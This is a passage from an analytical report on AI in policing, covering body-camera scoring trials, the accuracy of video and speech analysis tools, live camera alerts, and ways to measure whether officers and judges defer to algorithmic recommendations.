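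### The Arizona trial

A third trial had weaker results. *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* covers six months in two Arizona police departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande, which together had just under 100 officers. Officers who received Truleo's feedback earned more high ratings than those who did not, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction.

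A fall in force would matter more to the public than any rating, and it doesn't depend on the software's own scoring. But the researchers examined at least six kinds of outcome in two departments. If each of those 12 comparisons had a 5% chance of producing a false positive, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.95^12 = 46%

When the researchers combined the departments, use of force fell in only some analyses, and those results were sensitive to corrections for this problem. The trial may also have understated the effect, because officers in a small department's control group could easily learn from colleagues which phrases earned praise and start using them too.

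The research team also worked with a third, much larger agency, the Arizona Department of Public Safety, whose results should carry more weight if they are published.

Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?* discloses that the philanthropy supported both the Arizona research and Truleo. Arnold Ventures also paid for the trials in Colorado and South Carolina. This funding doesn't invalidate the randomised trials, but a funder with no stake in the product should pay for the next trial. Truleo's claim that use of force fell 36% in Alameda, California, comes from a company case study and deserves much less weight than the trials.

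### Better conduct or better scores

Officers quickly noticed what the software rated highly. Some in the Colorado and South Carolina trials told the researchers that they were deliberately adapting to Truleo's criteria. In Arizona, Truleo automatically emailed officers after a highly professional encounter. Michael White, one of the lead researchers, told Arnold Ventures that officers were "acutely aware" of what they could say to get an email.

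Adams asked whether this matters if the officer ends up treating people better. For some behaviour it doesn't, because the driver benefits from the words themselves, whatever the officer's motive. A driver is better off not being insulted, and a driver who learns why he was stopped can correct a mistake, for example by pointing out that the car on the list has a different plate.

Explanations may also keep encounters calm. A team led by the Stanford psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt analysed nearly 600 traffic stops in Oakland and found that they escalated more often when the officer began with orders instead of reasons. But officers may give more orders when a driver already seems dangerous, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference.

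Gaming the score does more harm when the words it measures are only a sign of something else, such as clarity or respect. An officer can pad an explanation to 26 words without making it clearer, or recite a courteous formula while ignoring what the driver says. Officers could also avoid difficult conversations or leave the camera off. In each case, the average score could rise while the public's experience stayed the same or got worse.

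The trials can't fully separate these possibilities, because Truleo supplied the feedback and apparently also the professionalism ratings used to measure success. Officers who received feedback had, in effect, been shown how they would be scored. The large fall in bad language is still good evidence of a real change, because it is hard to fake, but the rise in highly professional ratings is weaker evidence.

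A department could learn more by having people rate a random sample of recordings without knowing which officers received feedback. It could also plot the number of words in officers' explanations. If the software has a threshold at 25 words and explanations suddenly cluster just above it, officers are probably padding them. If explanations of all lengths have become longer and clearer, officers have probably changed how they deal with people. Complaints and injuries are useful too, but in a small department they are too rare to show much within a year.

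On this evidence, scoring is a reasonable way to reduce abusive language and find recordings for supervisors to watch. It is a poor basis for ranking officers, and supervisors should watch the encounter before disciplining an officer because of a score.

### The disputes in Seattle and Vallejo

Scoring can deter misconduct or otherwise influence officers only if they know about it, although a hidden system can still find misconduct. Seattle's police department had been trying Truleo since 2021, but the officers' union learned of this from news reports in early 2023.

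According to Carter's *Decision to halt program analyzing Seattle police bodycam video under scrutiny*, the department had just renewed the contract for two years and $400,000. Eight days after the renewal, an officer driving to an overdose call at 74 miles an hour killed Jaahnavi Kandula, a 23-year-old student. The body camera of Daniel Auderer, the police union's vice-president, recorded him laughing on a call with the union's president, Mike Solan, and saying Kandula "had limited value". Auderer later said he had been mocking the arguments lawyers would make.

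The department cancelled the contract two weeks after that call. Solan said it cancelled on the day he complained that officers felt spied on. The co-chair of a police oversight commission called the timing suspicious, but the reporting does not establish that the recording prompted the cancellation. Two news outlets had publicised the software in the days before the cancellation, and the American Civil Liberties Union had raised concerns about the privacy of people recorded, so the department had other reasons to reconsider.

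MIT Technology Review credits Truleo with flagging Auderer's remarks, but Carter reports that a police employee found them while reviewing audio for the investigation. Carter's account seems more likely, because the remarks reached the city's oversight office in August, six months after the contract ended. Truleo might have caught them earlier. Open Vallejo (2023) reports that the software attached a "risk" label to recordings containing words such as "dead".

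In Vallejo, California, nobody read the software's warnings. The police chief, Shawny Williams, introduced Truleo in 2021, and the police union sent him a grievance in January 2022 because he had not consulted the union first. That October, a Truleo employee reminded the deputy chief, Jason Ta, that supervisors had not reviewed the incidents the software had flagged. "I'll check it out soon," Ta replied, according to emails obtained by Open Vallejo. He became interim chief within a week and cancelled the contract a month later.

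On Twitter, Truleo blamed the cancellation on resistance to what the software had revealed, an explanation that served the company's interests. The union's president, Michael Nichelini, said he supported transparency but thought the software was a tool for discipline and a substitute for better leadership and pay. An auditor can learn more from the unread warnings than from the reason for the cancellation. A department that claims to review all its recordings should be able to say how many flagged incidents a person has opened, how long that took and what happened next.

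Solan told NPR that he did not oppose Truleo itself, but thought the union should be able to negotiate how the department uses it. That seems reasonable for a system that can affect officers' careers. An agreement could, for example, limit discipline to serious misconduct and let officers challenge a wrong transcript, but it should not let them suppress evidence of abuse.

Control over the recordings also matters to people outside the police. In Wisconsin, lawyers defending a man accused of sexual assault received 40 hours of police video before the trial. They transcribed it with a similar program, JusticeText, and found the lead investigator telling the alleged victim, "I don't want this on record." A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, saying the investigator's actions had irreparably harmed the defence. Without the transcripts, the lawyers would probably not have found the remark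 in time, though the transcripts did not prove the man innocent.

*Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo by legal scholars, argues that the footage should belong to the public, so that researchers and oversight bodies can analyse it too. Wider access would let outsiders find problems that a police chief would prefer to ignore. It would also reduce the privacy of people filmed in distress, so it would need strict limits on who could see the recordings and why.

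### Comparing software with human reviewers

A wrong transcript can produce a wrong score, and even a correct transcript may be a poor guide to how an officer behaved. Two studies compare human ratings with those of TrustStat, software from the company Polis Solutions that analyses speech and images.

In the first, officers in Virginia Beach had taken part in a randomised trial of de-escalation training. Human reviewers had watched hundreds of clips and noted particular behaviours, such as repeating commands. *Artificial intelligence in police research* reports the results when the researchers ran the same recordings through TrustStat.

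Officers who repeated commands got lower scores for respect. The correlation was −0.38, which means repeated commands accounted for about 14% of the variation in respect scores. Empathy and respect were more weakly correlated, at 0.22. The software's clarity score rose when officers issued more commands, so it may have been measuring authority instead of helpful communication.

Both methods led to the conclusion that the training had improved officers' communication, but on different evidence. Human reviewers found that trained officers were less likely to repeat commands and more likely to start a personal conversation. TrustStat's scores did not show those differences, but trained officers scored higher for respect, calm and tone. Polis Solutions also sells the training and declined to explain how TrustStat calculates its scores, citing trade secrets. An outsider therefore can't rule out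 that the software favours the style of speech the company teaches.

In the second study, *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (2026), 66 people rated ten videos from the Dallas police. Community members, police supervisors and academics gave median ratings between 90.5 and 93. TrustStat's median was 89.49, which did not differ significantly from any group's.

This is much weaker support than it seems. With only ten videos, even a sizeable disagreement could fail to reach statistical significance. Similar medians also don't show that the software distinguishes good encounters from bad ones, because a program that gave every video 89.49 would have the same median. A buyer should ask instead whether the software and the human reviewers gave the same recordings their lowest scores. Polis Solutions took part in this study as well.

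### Whether software can tell what happened

Some companies want to analyse the pictures as well as the speech, which could reveal an unreported use of force. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026), presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision in September, introduces a test for this built from real police recordings. According to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, the recordings came to 185 hours from police in Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia, and 33 students marked whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help.

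The researchers tested 12 general-purpose models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Llama-VID and Qwen 2.5VL. On one-minute clips, the most accurate models were right about 77% of the time and the least accurate 11%, so even the best missed basic facts in about one case in four. Developers had trained the models mostly on clear, well-lit video, whereas body cameras shake and often film in the dark.

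The percentages aren't estimates of what a department would get today, because these models are outdated and the researchers did not test commercial police products. Chung argued that even 95% accuracy would be too low for this work. Whether he is right depends on how the department uses the output.

Suppose officers draw a gun in ten of 1,000 clips, and software correctly classifies 95% of the clips with a drawn gun and 95% of those without. It will flag nine or ten of the real cases and about 50 clips in which nobody drew a gun. A supervisor who watches those 60 or so clips instead of all 1,000 saves a lot of time. But if the software writes "officer drew a gun" into the record without anyone checking, about five in six of those entries will be false.

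More recent models do better in some respects but still make too many mistakes to write the record alone. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested three 2026 models and its own system on 27 published British police recordings totalling 118 minutes. Each system had to list events such as handcuffing or an assault, give their times, transcribe the speech and identify each speaker.

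| System | Events the recording did not support | Speech assigned to the wrong speaker | Event score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's own system | 13.6% | 27.7% | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 30.8% | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 21.7% | 36.2% | 52.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 29.5% | 47.6% | 49.7 |

F1 combines precision with recall, which is the share of real events that the system finds:

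F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An event counted as found if the system identified its type correctly and the overlap between the system's time interval and the correct one was at least 30% of the total time the two covered. For example, if officers spent the first 20 seconds handcuffing someone and the system placed the handcuffing between seconds 10 and 30, the overlap was 10 seconds out of 30, or 33%, so the event counted as found.

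The speaker errors are the most worrying when software scores officers. An officer's rating suffers if the software attributes a driver's insult to the officer, and the driver may appear to have started the trouble if it attributes the officer's threat to the driver. Truleo uses different software, so its error rate could be higher or lower. Mustafa and Husain point out that two American departments routinely used such a system without anyone assessing its accuracy.

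All the systems did worst on recordings full of shouting or crowd noise, where the best F1 score was 49.7. Those are often the recordings that a supervisor most needs to understand. A vendor's single accuracy figure could hide this weakness if most of the test recordings were quiet traffic stops.

The British test is small, and news outlets had published 24 of its 27 recordings, so it contains far more violence than ordinary patrol. Another AI model judged whether the recordings supported each event. People checked 100 of its judgements and agreed with 96, but it accepted one of the 25 events they considered unsupported. The results are good evidence of the kinds of mistakes to expect, but much weaker evidence of how often a particular department would see them.

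### Finding unrecorded stops in New York

Imperfect software can still be valuable if it only chooses which recordings people watch. The best example is New York, where a federal court found the police department's stop-and-frisk practices unconstitutional in 2013 and a court-appointed monitor now checks its reforms. The monitor's team can watch only a few of the millions of recordings.

Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2026), in *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, trained models to recognise stops from what officers said. New York law divides police encounters into four levels. At the third, the officer detains someone and needs reasonable suspicion. An officer who detains someone but records a lower level avoids having to justify the stop.

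The models distinguished lower-level encounters from stops with 72% to 91% accuracy, according to the University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities*. Reviewers who watched the quarter of the footage that the models ranked highest could find more than half of the undocumented stops that earlier manual audits had identified.

If 1,000 recordings contained 40 undocumented stops, reviewers who watched 250 at random would find about ten. With the models' help, they would find more than 20. Up to half of the stops would still be in footage that nobody watched, so a monitor should keep checking some recordings at random. Otherwise, officers could learn which phrases attract attention, and the monitor could not tell that they had.

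The researchers also examined nearly 1,800 encounters in which officers asked for consent to a search. Officers used the word "search" in about 46% of them and "consent" in about 13%. Many asked something vaguer, such as "Do you mind if I check?" A person who hears that may not realise they can refuse. If a department scored officers on asking clearly, their motive for doing so would hardly matter, because the person would still learn that they could refuse.

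Among encounters that officers logged at the lower levels, those with Black and Hispanic people sounded more like stops than similar ones with white people, partly because officers gave more commands and swore more. Some may have been stops that officers failed to log as stops, while in others officers may have used harsher language without detaining anyone. The models can direct reviewers to these recordings, but a person has to decide which explanation is right.

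### Asking the camera a question

Scoring comes too late to affect the encounter being scored, but officers can use Axon Assistant during an encounter. They speak to an Axon Body 4 camera, and it plays a reply. Axon (2025) introduced the product as offering translation in more than 50 languages and general answers drawn from the web.

A related tool, Policy Chat, uses department-approved documents to answer questions and links to the passages it used. Axon first offered it on computers and phones and planned to add it to the camera later in 2025. Axon says the tool is "not intended for emergency decisions, legal advice, or high-risk situations".

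Those limits are sensible but hard to apply on the street. Axon's own example of when an officer might need a quick answer is a traffic stop, where the officer may well want to know whether the rules allow a search of the car. That is partly a legal question, and the stop can also become dangerous before the answer arrives. A department that buys the tool should give its officers examples of questions they may not ask, and check the logs for those questions.

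An officer who asks for information has more control than one who receives an unrequested alert. But officers can easily end up treating the answer as an order, because few will want to explain why they ignored what they took to be department policy. Police manuals can be long and contradictory, as Lipsky observed, so the software may quote one rule correctly and leave out another that allows more choice. The link to the original helps an officer at a desk, but one who hears the answer through a camera on a dark road is less likely to read it.

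Officers also need to know whether an answer came from the department's manual or from the web, because the two may sound equally authoritative in the same voice.

Translation carries a different risk because the officer may be unable to check it independently. If the software translates a clear request for consent as an order, a driver may open the boot believing he has to. Axon says the feature does not replace certified interpreters in high-priority incidents. The recording preserves both languages, so a reviewer can ask an interpreter to check a sample of searches that followed a translated request.

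### Axon Guardian

On 24 October 2026, Axon (2026) announced Guardian, a set of features that raise alerts during an encounter. The first features include Escalation Detection and Approach Alert. Axon had not yet set release dates, and its announcement contained no figures for accuracy or false alerts.

Escalation Detection looks for signs of conflict while an officer's camera is recording. It sends an alert to Fusus, Axon's software for real-time crime centres, where a person watches the live video and decides whether to act. This reviewer has more information than someone looking at a single flagged image, and can stop the alert before it reaches anyone else. But if the reviewer sends help, the responding officers still depend on how the reviewer or dispatcher describes the situation.

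An officer who knows that raised voices will bring a supervisor onto the video may try harder to calm things down, or may avoid giving a necessary warning loudly. If staff in the crime centre come to rely on the alerts, they may stop checking on officers whose cameras haven't triggered any, and so miss someone quietly threatening an officer.

Axon's Approach Alert warns the officer directly, through the car's display and the body camera, when the in-car camera system detects that the door of a stopped vehicle has opened. Axon presents this as a safety feature, and it could help an officer who is looking down at a screen. The officer can usually check the alert in a second by looking up.

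An open door reveals little about the person getting out, who may be about to attack the officer or just hand over some papers. Given the results of Taylor's simulator experiment, the alert should report only that a door has opened, without a word like "threat".

### What is known about live use

No published independent trial seems to have tested how live body-camera alerts or spoken policy answers affect officers' decisions. The Truleo trials did not test this, because officers had hours to think about the feedback they received. Edmonton's trial of face matching on body cameras did not send officers live alerts.

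In the closest experiment on one of Axon's own AI products, Adams's team randomly gave half of a department's patrol officers access to Draft One, which turns body-camera audio into a draft report. Officers with access took as long to finish their reports as those without it, although Axon had advertised large time savings. About half of the officers who used the software still said it had made them faster.

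Satisfied users are therefore weak evidence that a live tool works. A department should first run the alerts silently, as police in Edmonton did, and compare them with the video. For Escalation Detection, people should also watch a random sample of encounters without alerts, because checking only the alerts would find false alarms but not the fights that the software missed.

Approach Alert is easier to test because a door is either open or shut. Staff can park different vehicles behind one another by day, at night and in heavy rain, and open their doors a few hundred times. If the system misses none of 300 openings, its true miss rate under those conditions is probably below 1%. (When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a rough upper limit.)

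That test would not show how the software affects the officer. An officer who trusts the camera to watch the car may look up less often, just as students in the flight-simulator experiment missed events that their aid did not flag. Before buying the feature, a police academy could train some officers with it and others without it, then open a car door without sounding the alert and record how many in each group notice.

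## Measuring whether officers defer to the system

Deference to an alert is hard to detect because the log contains the same entry whether an officer trusted the software without thinking or looked at the evidence and agreed. Departments therefore tend to count what they can, such as how often officers override the system. That number is a poor guide to deference, but a department can get a better one by running some test alerts and having reviewers check a sample of real ones.

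### Experiments in the Netherlands

The most direct evidence about police officers comes from a study of 124 Dutch officers, *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023). Each officer read up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the offenders had fled, and the officer had to choose which of two places to go to to help close off the area. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two.

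The researchers had learned from interviews with officers which place police would normally favour. Cash-machine robbers, for example, usually escape by motorway in fast cars, so an experienced officer would go to the motorway entrance. The system randomly recommended either the favoured place or the other one, and sometimes added a short reason. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

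| Advice | Average trust without a reason | Average trust with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted usual police judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Matched usual police judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted matching advice about 0.4 of a point more. Explanations made no significant difference, although the results are compatible with a benefit of up to 0.4 of a point.

Officers who trusted the advice more were only slightly more likely to follow it. The coefficients in the article imply that a 0.4-point increase in trust would raise the share following the advice from about 57% to 59%. Whether the advice matched the officer's own view probably had a larger effect, since an officer who already favours the motorway will go there whatever the software recommends. But the article doesn't report how many officers in each group followed the advice.

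Selten and colleagues conclude that officers don't trust AI blindly and that their discretion could correct faulty recommendations. This is true of mistakes that surprise an officer. But, as the researchers warn, judging advice by their own assumptions also leads officers to accept mistakes that fit those assumptions and reject correct advice that doesn't. Neither location was the right answer in this experiment, so it can't show whether the officers' own judgement would have made the result better or worse.

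Some officers chose a location without any advice. The researchers left this group out because they could not use it to test their hypotheses. But comparing it with the other groups would have been the best measure of deference in the experiment, since it would show how many officers chose a different location because of the software.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first two, they gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

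The second experiment did find selective adherence. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from a person or a machine. The third experiment, with more than 1,300 civil servants, did not find this pattern. That experiment took place soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used in childcare benefits, and the researchers suggest the scandal had made civil servants more alert to bias.

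These results don't contradict the 1999 flight experiment, in which students followed 65% of false prompts, because the two studies measured different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared responses to advice from experts and algorithms, so they would find no automation bias even if people followed bad advice from both far too often. A driver whom police wrongly detain is no better off because the officer would have believed a colleague just as readily.

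### Why patrol may be different

Officers in the Dutch experiment answered an online survey. They knew what crime had happened and which way the offenders had gone, so they could form their own opinion and compare the advice with it. Selten and colleagues acknowledge that officers in the field often work in small teams and must decide quickly, which may change how they respond. Officers on patrol also often have no earlier opinion to compare with an alert.

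The two possible mistakes on patrol also differ more in how bad they are. Going to the wrong end of town does about as much harm whichever end it is, but ignoring a real gunman could be far worse than confronting an innocent person. An officer who considers it 20 times as bad should act on any alert with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of being right. That officer will follow nearly every alert while believing that most of them are wrong. A reviewer can then learn more from how the officer approached, such as whether they kept their distance and looked for the weapon first, than from whether they went.

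Taylor's simulator study suggests that an alert can also affect what an officer perceives, not just whether the officer agrees with it. An online survey can't detect this because it states the facts in plain words and leaves them on the screen. A test of deference on patrol therefore needs to show officers something ambiguous for a limited time.

How much officers defer may also change as they get used to a system. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias occurs mainly in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems, which police work doesn't yet have. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters, suggests why reliability might matter. Recruiters working with lower-quality AI learned to interact with it better and improved their performance. If police officers react similarly, they may check alerts less carefully as the software gets better, so test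 results from a system's first month may not hold in its third year.

### Risk scores in daily police work

Fieldwork suggests that officers use their judgement in ways a log wouldn't record. *Algorithmic policing* (Marciniak, 2022) reports 2018 interviews with seven people in a mid-sized English police force. They used software that ranks known offenders by multiplying each offender's risk of reoffending by a harm score, in which a murder counts for 100 points and a burglary for 40.

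The interviewees described checking high scores against the case files. One woman was on a most-wanted list because police had arrested her and more than 20 other people in a murder inquiry. Staff removed her after seeing in the records that police had not charged her. In another case, officers had attended a dispute between two brothers without realising how dangerous it was. A high score led a colleague to check the history of the brother who had made a threat, and the police introduced much stricter safeguards.

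These examples of real oversight may not be typical. All seven interviewees were experienced users whom the force had identified as especially engaged with the software, and they were describing their own habits. Marciniak presents the study as a starting point for research rather than a representative picture.

The interviews also show why officers may find a score hard to ignore even if they doubt it. A chief inspector feared that after a serious incident somebody would point to a high score and ask, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" Just looking at a score and recording a decision offered some protection.

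Albright found a similar pattern among American bail judges, who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. This is consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the same decision. An officer may likewise follow an alert to avoid blame rather than because the evidence is convincing, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that officers trust the software.

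Inaction is just as ambiguous. The same chief inspector could deal with perhaps the top one or two people on the list, and chose between them on "gut instinct". A log would show that police had not acted on the other names, but nobody had decided that those scores were wrong. An auditor should count a case as an override only if there is evidence that somebody considered and rejected the alert.

Lauren Waardenburg and colleagues did fieldwork in the Netherlands on police intelligence analysts, who work between the crime prediction software and patrol officers. According to Marciniak's summary, the analysts edited the predictions and largely abandoned them, because police managers expected an explanation of why an area deserved attention. An officer who goes wherever the briefing says may therefore be deferring to an analyst rather than to an algorithm. Comparing the system's original output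 with the briefing would reveal this, but asking patrol officers how often they follow the system would not.

Departments' rules can also affect how often officers follow a system. Albert Meijer, Lukas Lorenz and Martijn Wessels compared similar predictive policing systems in the Netherlands and Germany. According to Selten and colleagues, Dutch officers treated theirs as a "helping hand", while German officers could less easily depart from the recommendations. If two forces use the same software and one follows it more often, the reason may be its rules rather than its officers.

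### Spain's VioGén

The best-known figure on how rarely police change a risk score comes from Spain. When a woman reports domestic violence, an officer asks her a series of questions, such as whether her attacker used a weapon or showed controlling behaviour. A program called VioGén converts the answers into a risk level, which determines how much protection she gets. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* says that at the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on her from time to time. At the highest, they may give her an alarm button, track the attacker's movements or guard her house. Officers repeat the assessment periodically, and prosecutors and judges also see the score.

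Officers can change Viogén's risk score if the evidence warrants it, but they keep it in 95% of cases, according to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. Eticas concludes that officers are in effect leaving the decision to the software. A New York Times investigation also put the figure at about 95%.

The figure alone doesn't justify that conclusion. If the score is usually reasonable, a careful officer will usually keep it. Officers also influence the score itself, because they ask the questions and enter the answers. Marciniak cites research on probation staff who used their control over the data to get a score that matched their own judgement. A separate risk tool in northern Spain leaves a lot of room for officers' personal opinions, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*. In such a system, an officer might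 determine the score through the answers they enter and so never need to override it.

The 95% does set a limit on how many errors officers can have corrected:

largest possible share of wrong scores corrected = share of scores changed ÷ share of scores that were wrong

Officers who changed 5% of VioGén's scores could have corrected at most a quarter of the errors if 20% of scores were wrong, but all of them if only 2% were wrong. The share of wrong scores is unknown, so nobody outside the system can tell which case is closer to the truth.

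Individual deaths can't settle whether officers defer to the system. In 2022, VioGén rated Lobna Hemid as low risk. Police in Madrid accepted the score, and she went home with no further protection. Seven weeks later her husband killed her, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports a similar case.

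But women rated low risk can still be killed, even if the ratings are as accurate as possible. Spain had more than 100,000 active cases in November 2024, and VioGén had rated about 85% of the women as facing little risk of another attack. If one in 10,000 of those 85,000 women were killed in a year, there would be eight or nine deaths. After a death, it is more useful to ask whether the officer knew something important that the score left out. The same investigation found that the system had reduced repeat attacks overall.

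Eticas offered to audit VioGén confidentially and for free, but the interior ministry never accepted. Eticas (2024) therefore examined the system from outside, with help from the Ana Bella Foundation, which works with women who have survived domestic violence. Eticas reports that only 35% of women knew their risk score, so the rest could not have told an officer that it looked too low. *The External Audit of the VioGen System* also recommends that officers justify each score in writing. This would give an auditor something to examine, although officers in a hurry might write the same sentence every time.

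The Spanish government overhauled the system in January 2025, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The new version, VioGén 2, dropped the lowest category, for women with no appreciable risk, so every assessed woman is now rated at least low risk. This protects women at the bottom of the scale without relying on officers to notice a mistake. But it would not have changed Hemid's rating, which was already one level above the dropped category, and it doesn't make officers more likely to correct a score that is too low.

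### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose three groups of officers each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 200 are right and 800 are wrong. Group A acts on 95% of all alerts. Group B acts on 70%, chosen at random. Group C checks the evidence and acts on 95% of the right alerts and 60% of the wrong ones.

| Group | Right alerts acted on | Wrong alerts acted on | Override rate | Discrimination score |
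|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190 of 200 (95%) | 760 of 800 (95%) | 5% | 0 |
| B | 140 of 200 (70%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | 30% | 0 |
| C | 190 of 200 (95%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 33% | 0.35 |

Groups B and C override alerts about equally often, but group B's decisions are no better than chance. It ignores 60 correct alerts, while group C ignores ten. A department that tracked only the override rate would consider their oversight equally good.

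The last column measures how well officers tell right alerts from wrong ones (discrimination in the sense of telling things apart, not of treating people unfairly):

discrimination score = share of right alerts acted on − share of wrong alerts acted on

A score of 0 means officers act on correct and wrong alerts at the same rate, so their oversight is nominal. A score of 1 means they act on every correct alert and no wrong ones. A negative score means they would do better by reversing their decisions. Medical researchers use the same calculation, called Youden's index, to judge diagnostic tests.

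The share of overrides that were justified is not a good substitute. In group B, 240 of the 300 overrides concerned wrong alerts, so 80% were justified. But 80% of all the alerts were wrong, so an officer overriding alerts at random would do equally well. In group C, 97% of overrides were justified.

On this scale, the students in the flight experiment scored about 0.29. In Taylor's simulator, where officers decided whether to shoot, they scored 0.72 when dispatch had not mentioned an object and 0.38 after a false report of a gun. The two tasks are too different to compare students with police officers. The drop within Taylor's experiment is more informative because the officers faced the same scene and only the message differed.

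The score doesn't reflect how serious each kind of mistake is. Officers who acted on 40% of right alerts and 5% of wrong ones would also score 0.35, but they would ignore 120 of the 200 right alerts. Ignoring that many might be acceptable if the alerts were about unpaid parking fines, but disastrous if they were about shootings. A department should report both percentages and the difference between them, separately for each action.

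The score is also unreliable when it is based on few alerts. If an officer with group C's habits handled 50 alerts, ten of them correct, the score could easily fall anywhere between 0.15 and 0.55. Departments should therefore use it to assess a system, a shift or a training course, not to rank individual officers.

### Finding out which ignored alerts were right

The discrimination score requires information that departments often don't have. If an officer ignores a plate alert and the car drives away, nobody learns whether it was stolen. Bail decisions raise the same problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, explain that researchers can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. They also can't assume that jailed and released defendants with similar records are equally risky, since the judge may have jailed some of them for reasons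 that aren't in the data.

Training offers one way around this, because an instructor who writes the test alerts knows which are right. Officers could receive plate, face or camera alerts during simulator exercises, under time pressure and with ambiguous scenes to judge. The share of wrong alerts should resemble the share on the street, since officers who notice that half the alerts are false will probably check more carefully than usual. They may also be more careful because they know they are being tested. A good score in training is therefore only mildly reassuring, but a poor one is a serious warning. Sending false alerts to officers on duty would be more realistic, but it could lead them to hold an innocent person at gunpoint.

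Blind review can measure whether officers defer to alerts on real shifts. Reviewers take a random sample of alerts and judge whether each one was right without knowing what the officer did. If they knew, they might assume that an alert was right because the officer acted on it. For a plate alert, they can read the photograph and ask the agency that listed the plate whether the listing was current. For a camera alert, they can watch the rest of the footage.

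Most of the sample should come from alerts that officers ignored, since those are the ones nobody has checked. Suppose reviewers check 100 of the 330 alerts that group C ignored and find that three were right. That suggests about ten right alerts among all 330. Allowing for chance, the true number probably lies between three and 25, which would put the discrimination score between about 0.27 and 0.39. Even a sample this small is enough to distinguish group C from group B. The reviewers should also see some alerts on which officers acted, so that they can't guess the officer's decision from an alert's presence in the sample.

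A department might instead calculate how many correct alerts officers ignored from a general estimate of precision. This is much riskier. If the department put precision at 25% when the true figure was 20%, it would get a score of 0.12 for group C instead of 0.35.

Neither approach works well for gunshot alerts, most of which remain unconfirmed even after officers respond. Without thorough daylight searches, a department can't calculate a meaningful score for these alerts on real shifts and has to rely on training.

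### Comparing people who receive similar cases

The remaining approach is to compare people who handle similar cases but act on them at different rates. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses this approach to study 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, based on records of 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020.

For each defendant, the judges received risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain the person before trial. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain, for an overall rate of 18%. By law they could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime, so the researchers had a clear standard for judging the judges' decisions.

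The researchers first had to estimate how many detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Which judge was on duty depended almost entirely on chance, so judges on comparable shifts saw similar defendants. If a judge released nearly everyone below a certain risk score, that judge's cases showed how often the whole group would commit misconduct. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers looked at how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges and extended that trend to a release rate of 100%.

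They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who detains more people will usually see less misconduct. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of those 80 misbehave, a rate of 20%. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have misbehaved, the algorithm's rate is 17.5%, and the judge's choices have added 2.5 percentage points. In the actual data, judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 points on average, or 15%.

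When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, much like groups B and C, so counting overrides could not have told them apart.

The more accurate and less accurate judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a defendant from another of their cases was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the more accurate judges said they paid more attention to mental health, substance abuse and what defendants could afford. They were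 also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

One objection is that the judges may have had other goals, such as preventing violent crime in particular, rather than simply making mistakes. Angelova and colleagues tested several alternatives, including counting only new violent offences, and found similar results. Their estimates for individual judges were still too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, so they reported only the shares.

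The 90% figure shouldn't be used as a prediction for police officers, because these judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing began, whereas an officer can look at the car or the person and may see something decisive. The algorithm was also fairly good at its task. By contrast, when 80% of a system's alerts are wrong, even a random override is usually correct. But the study is strong evidence against treating frequent overrides as a sign of good oversight, and against assuming that experienced people improve on a system whenever they disagree with it.

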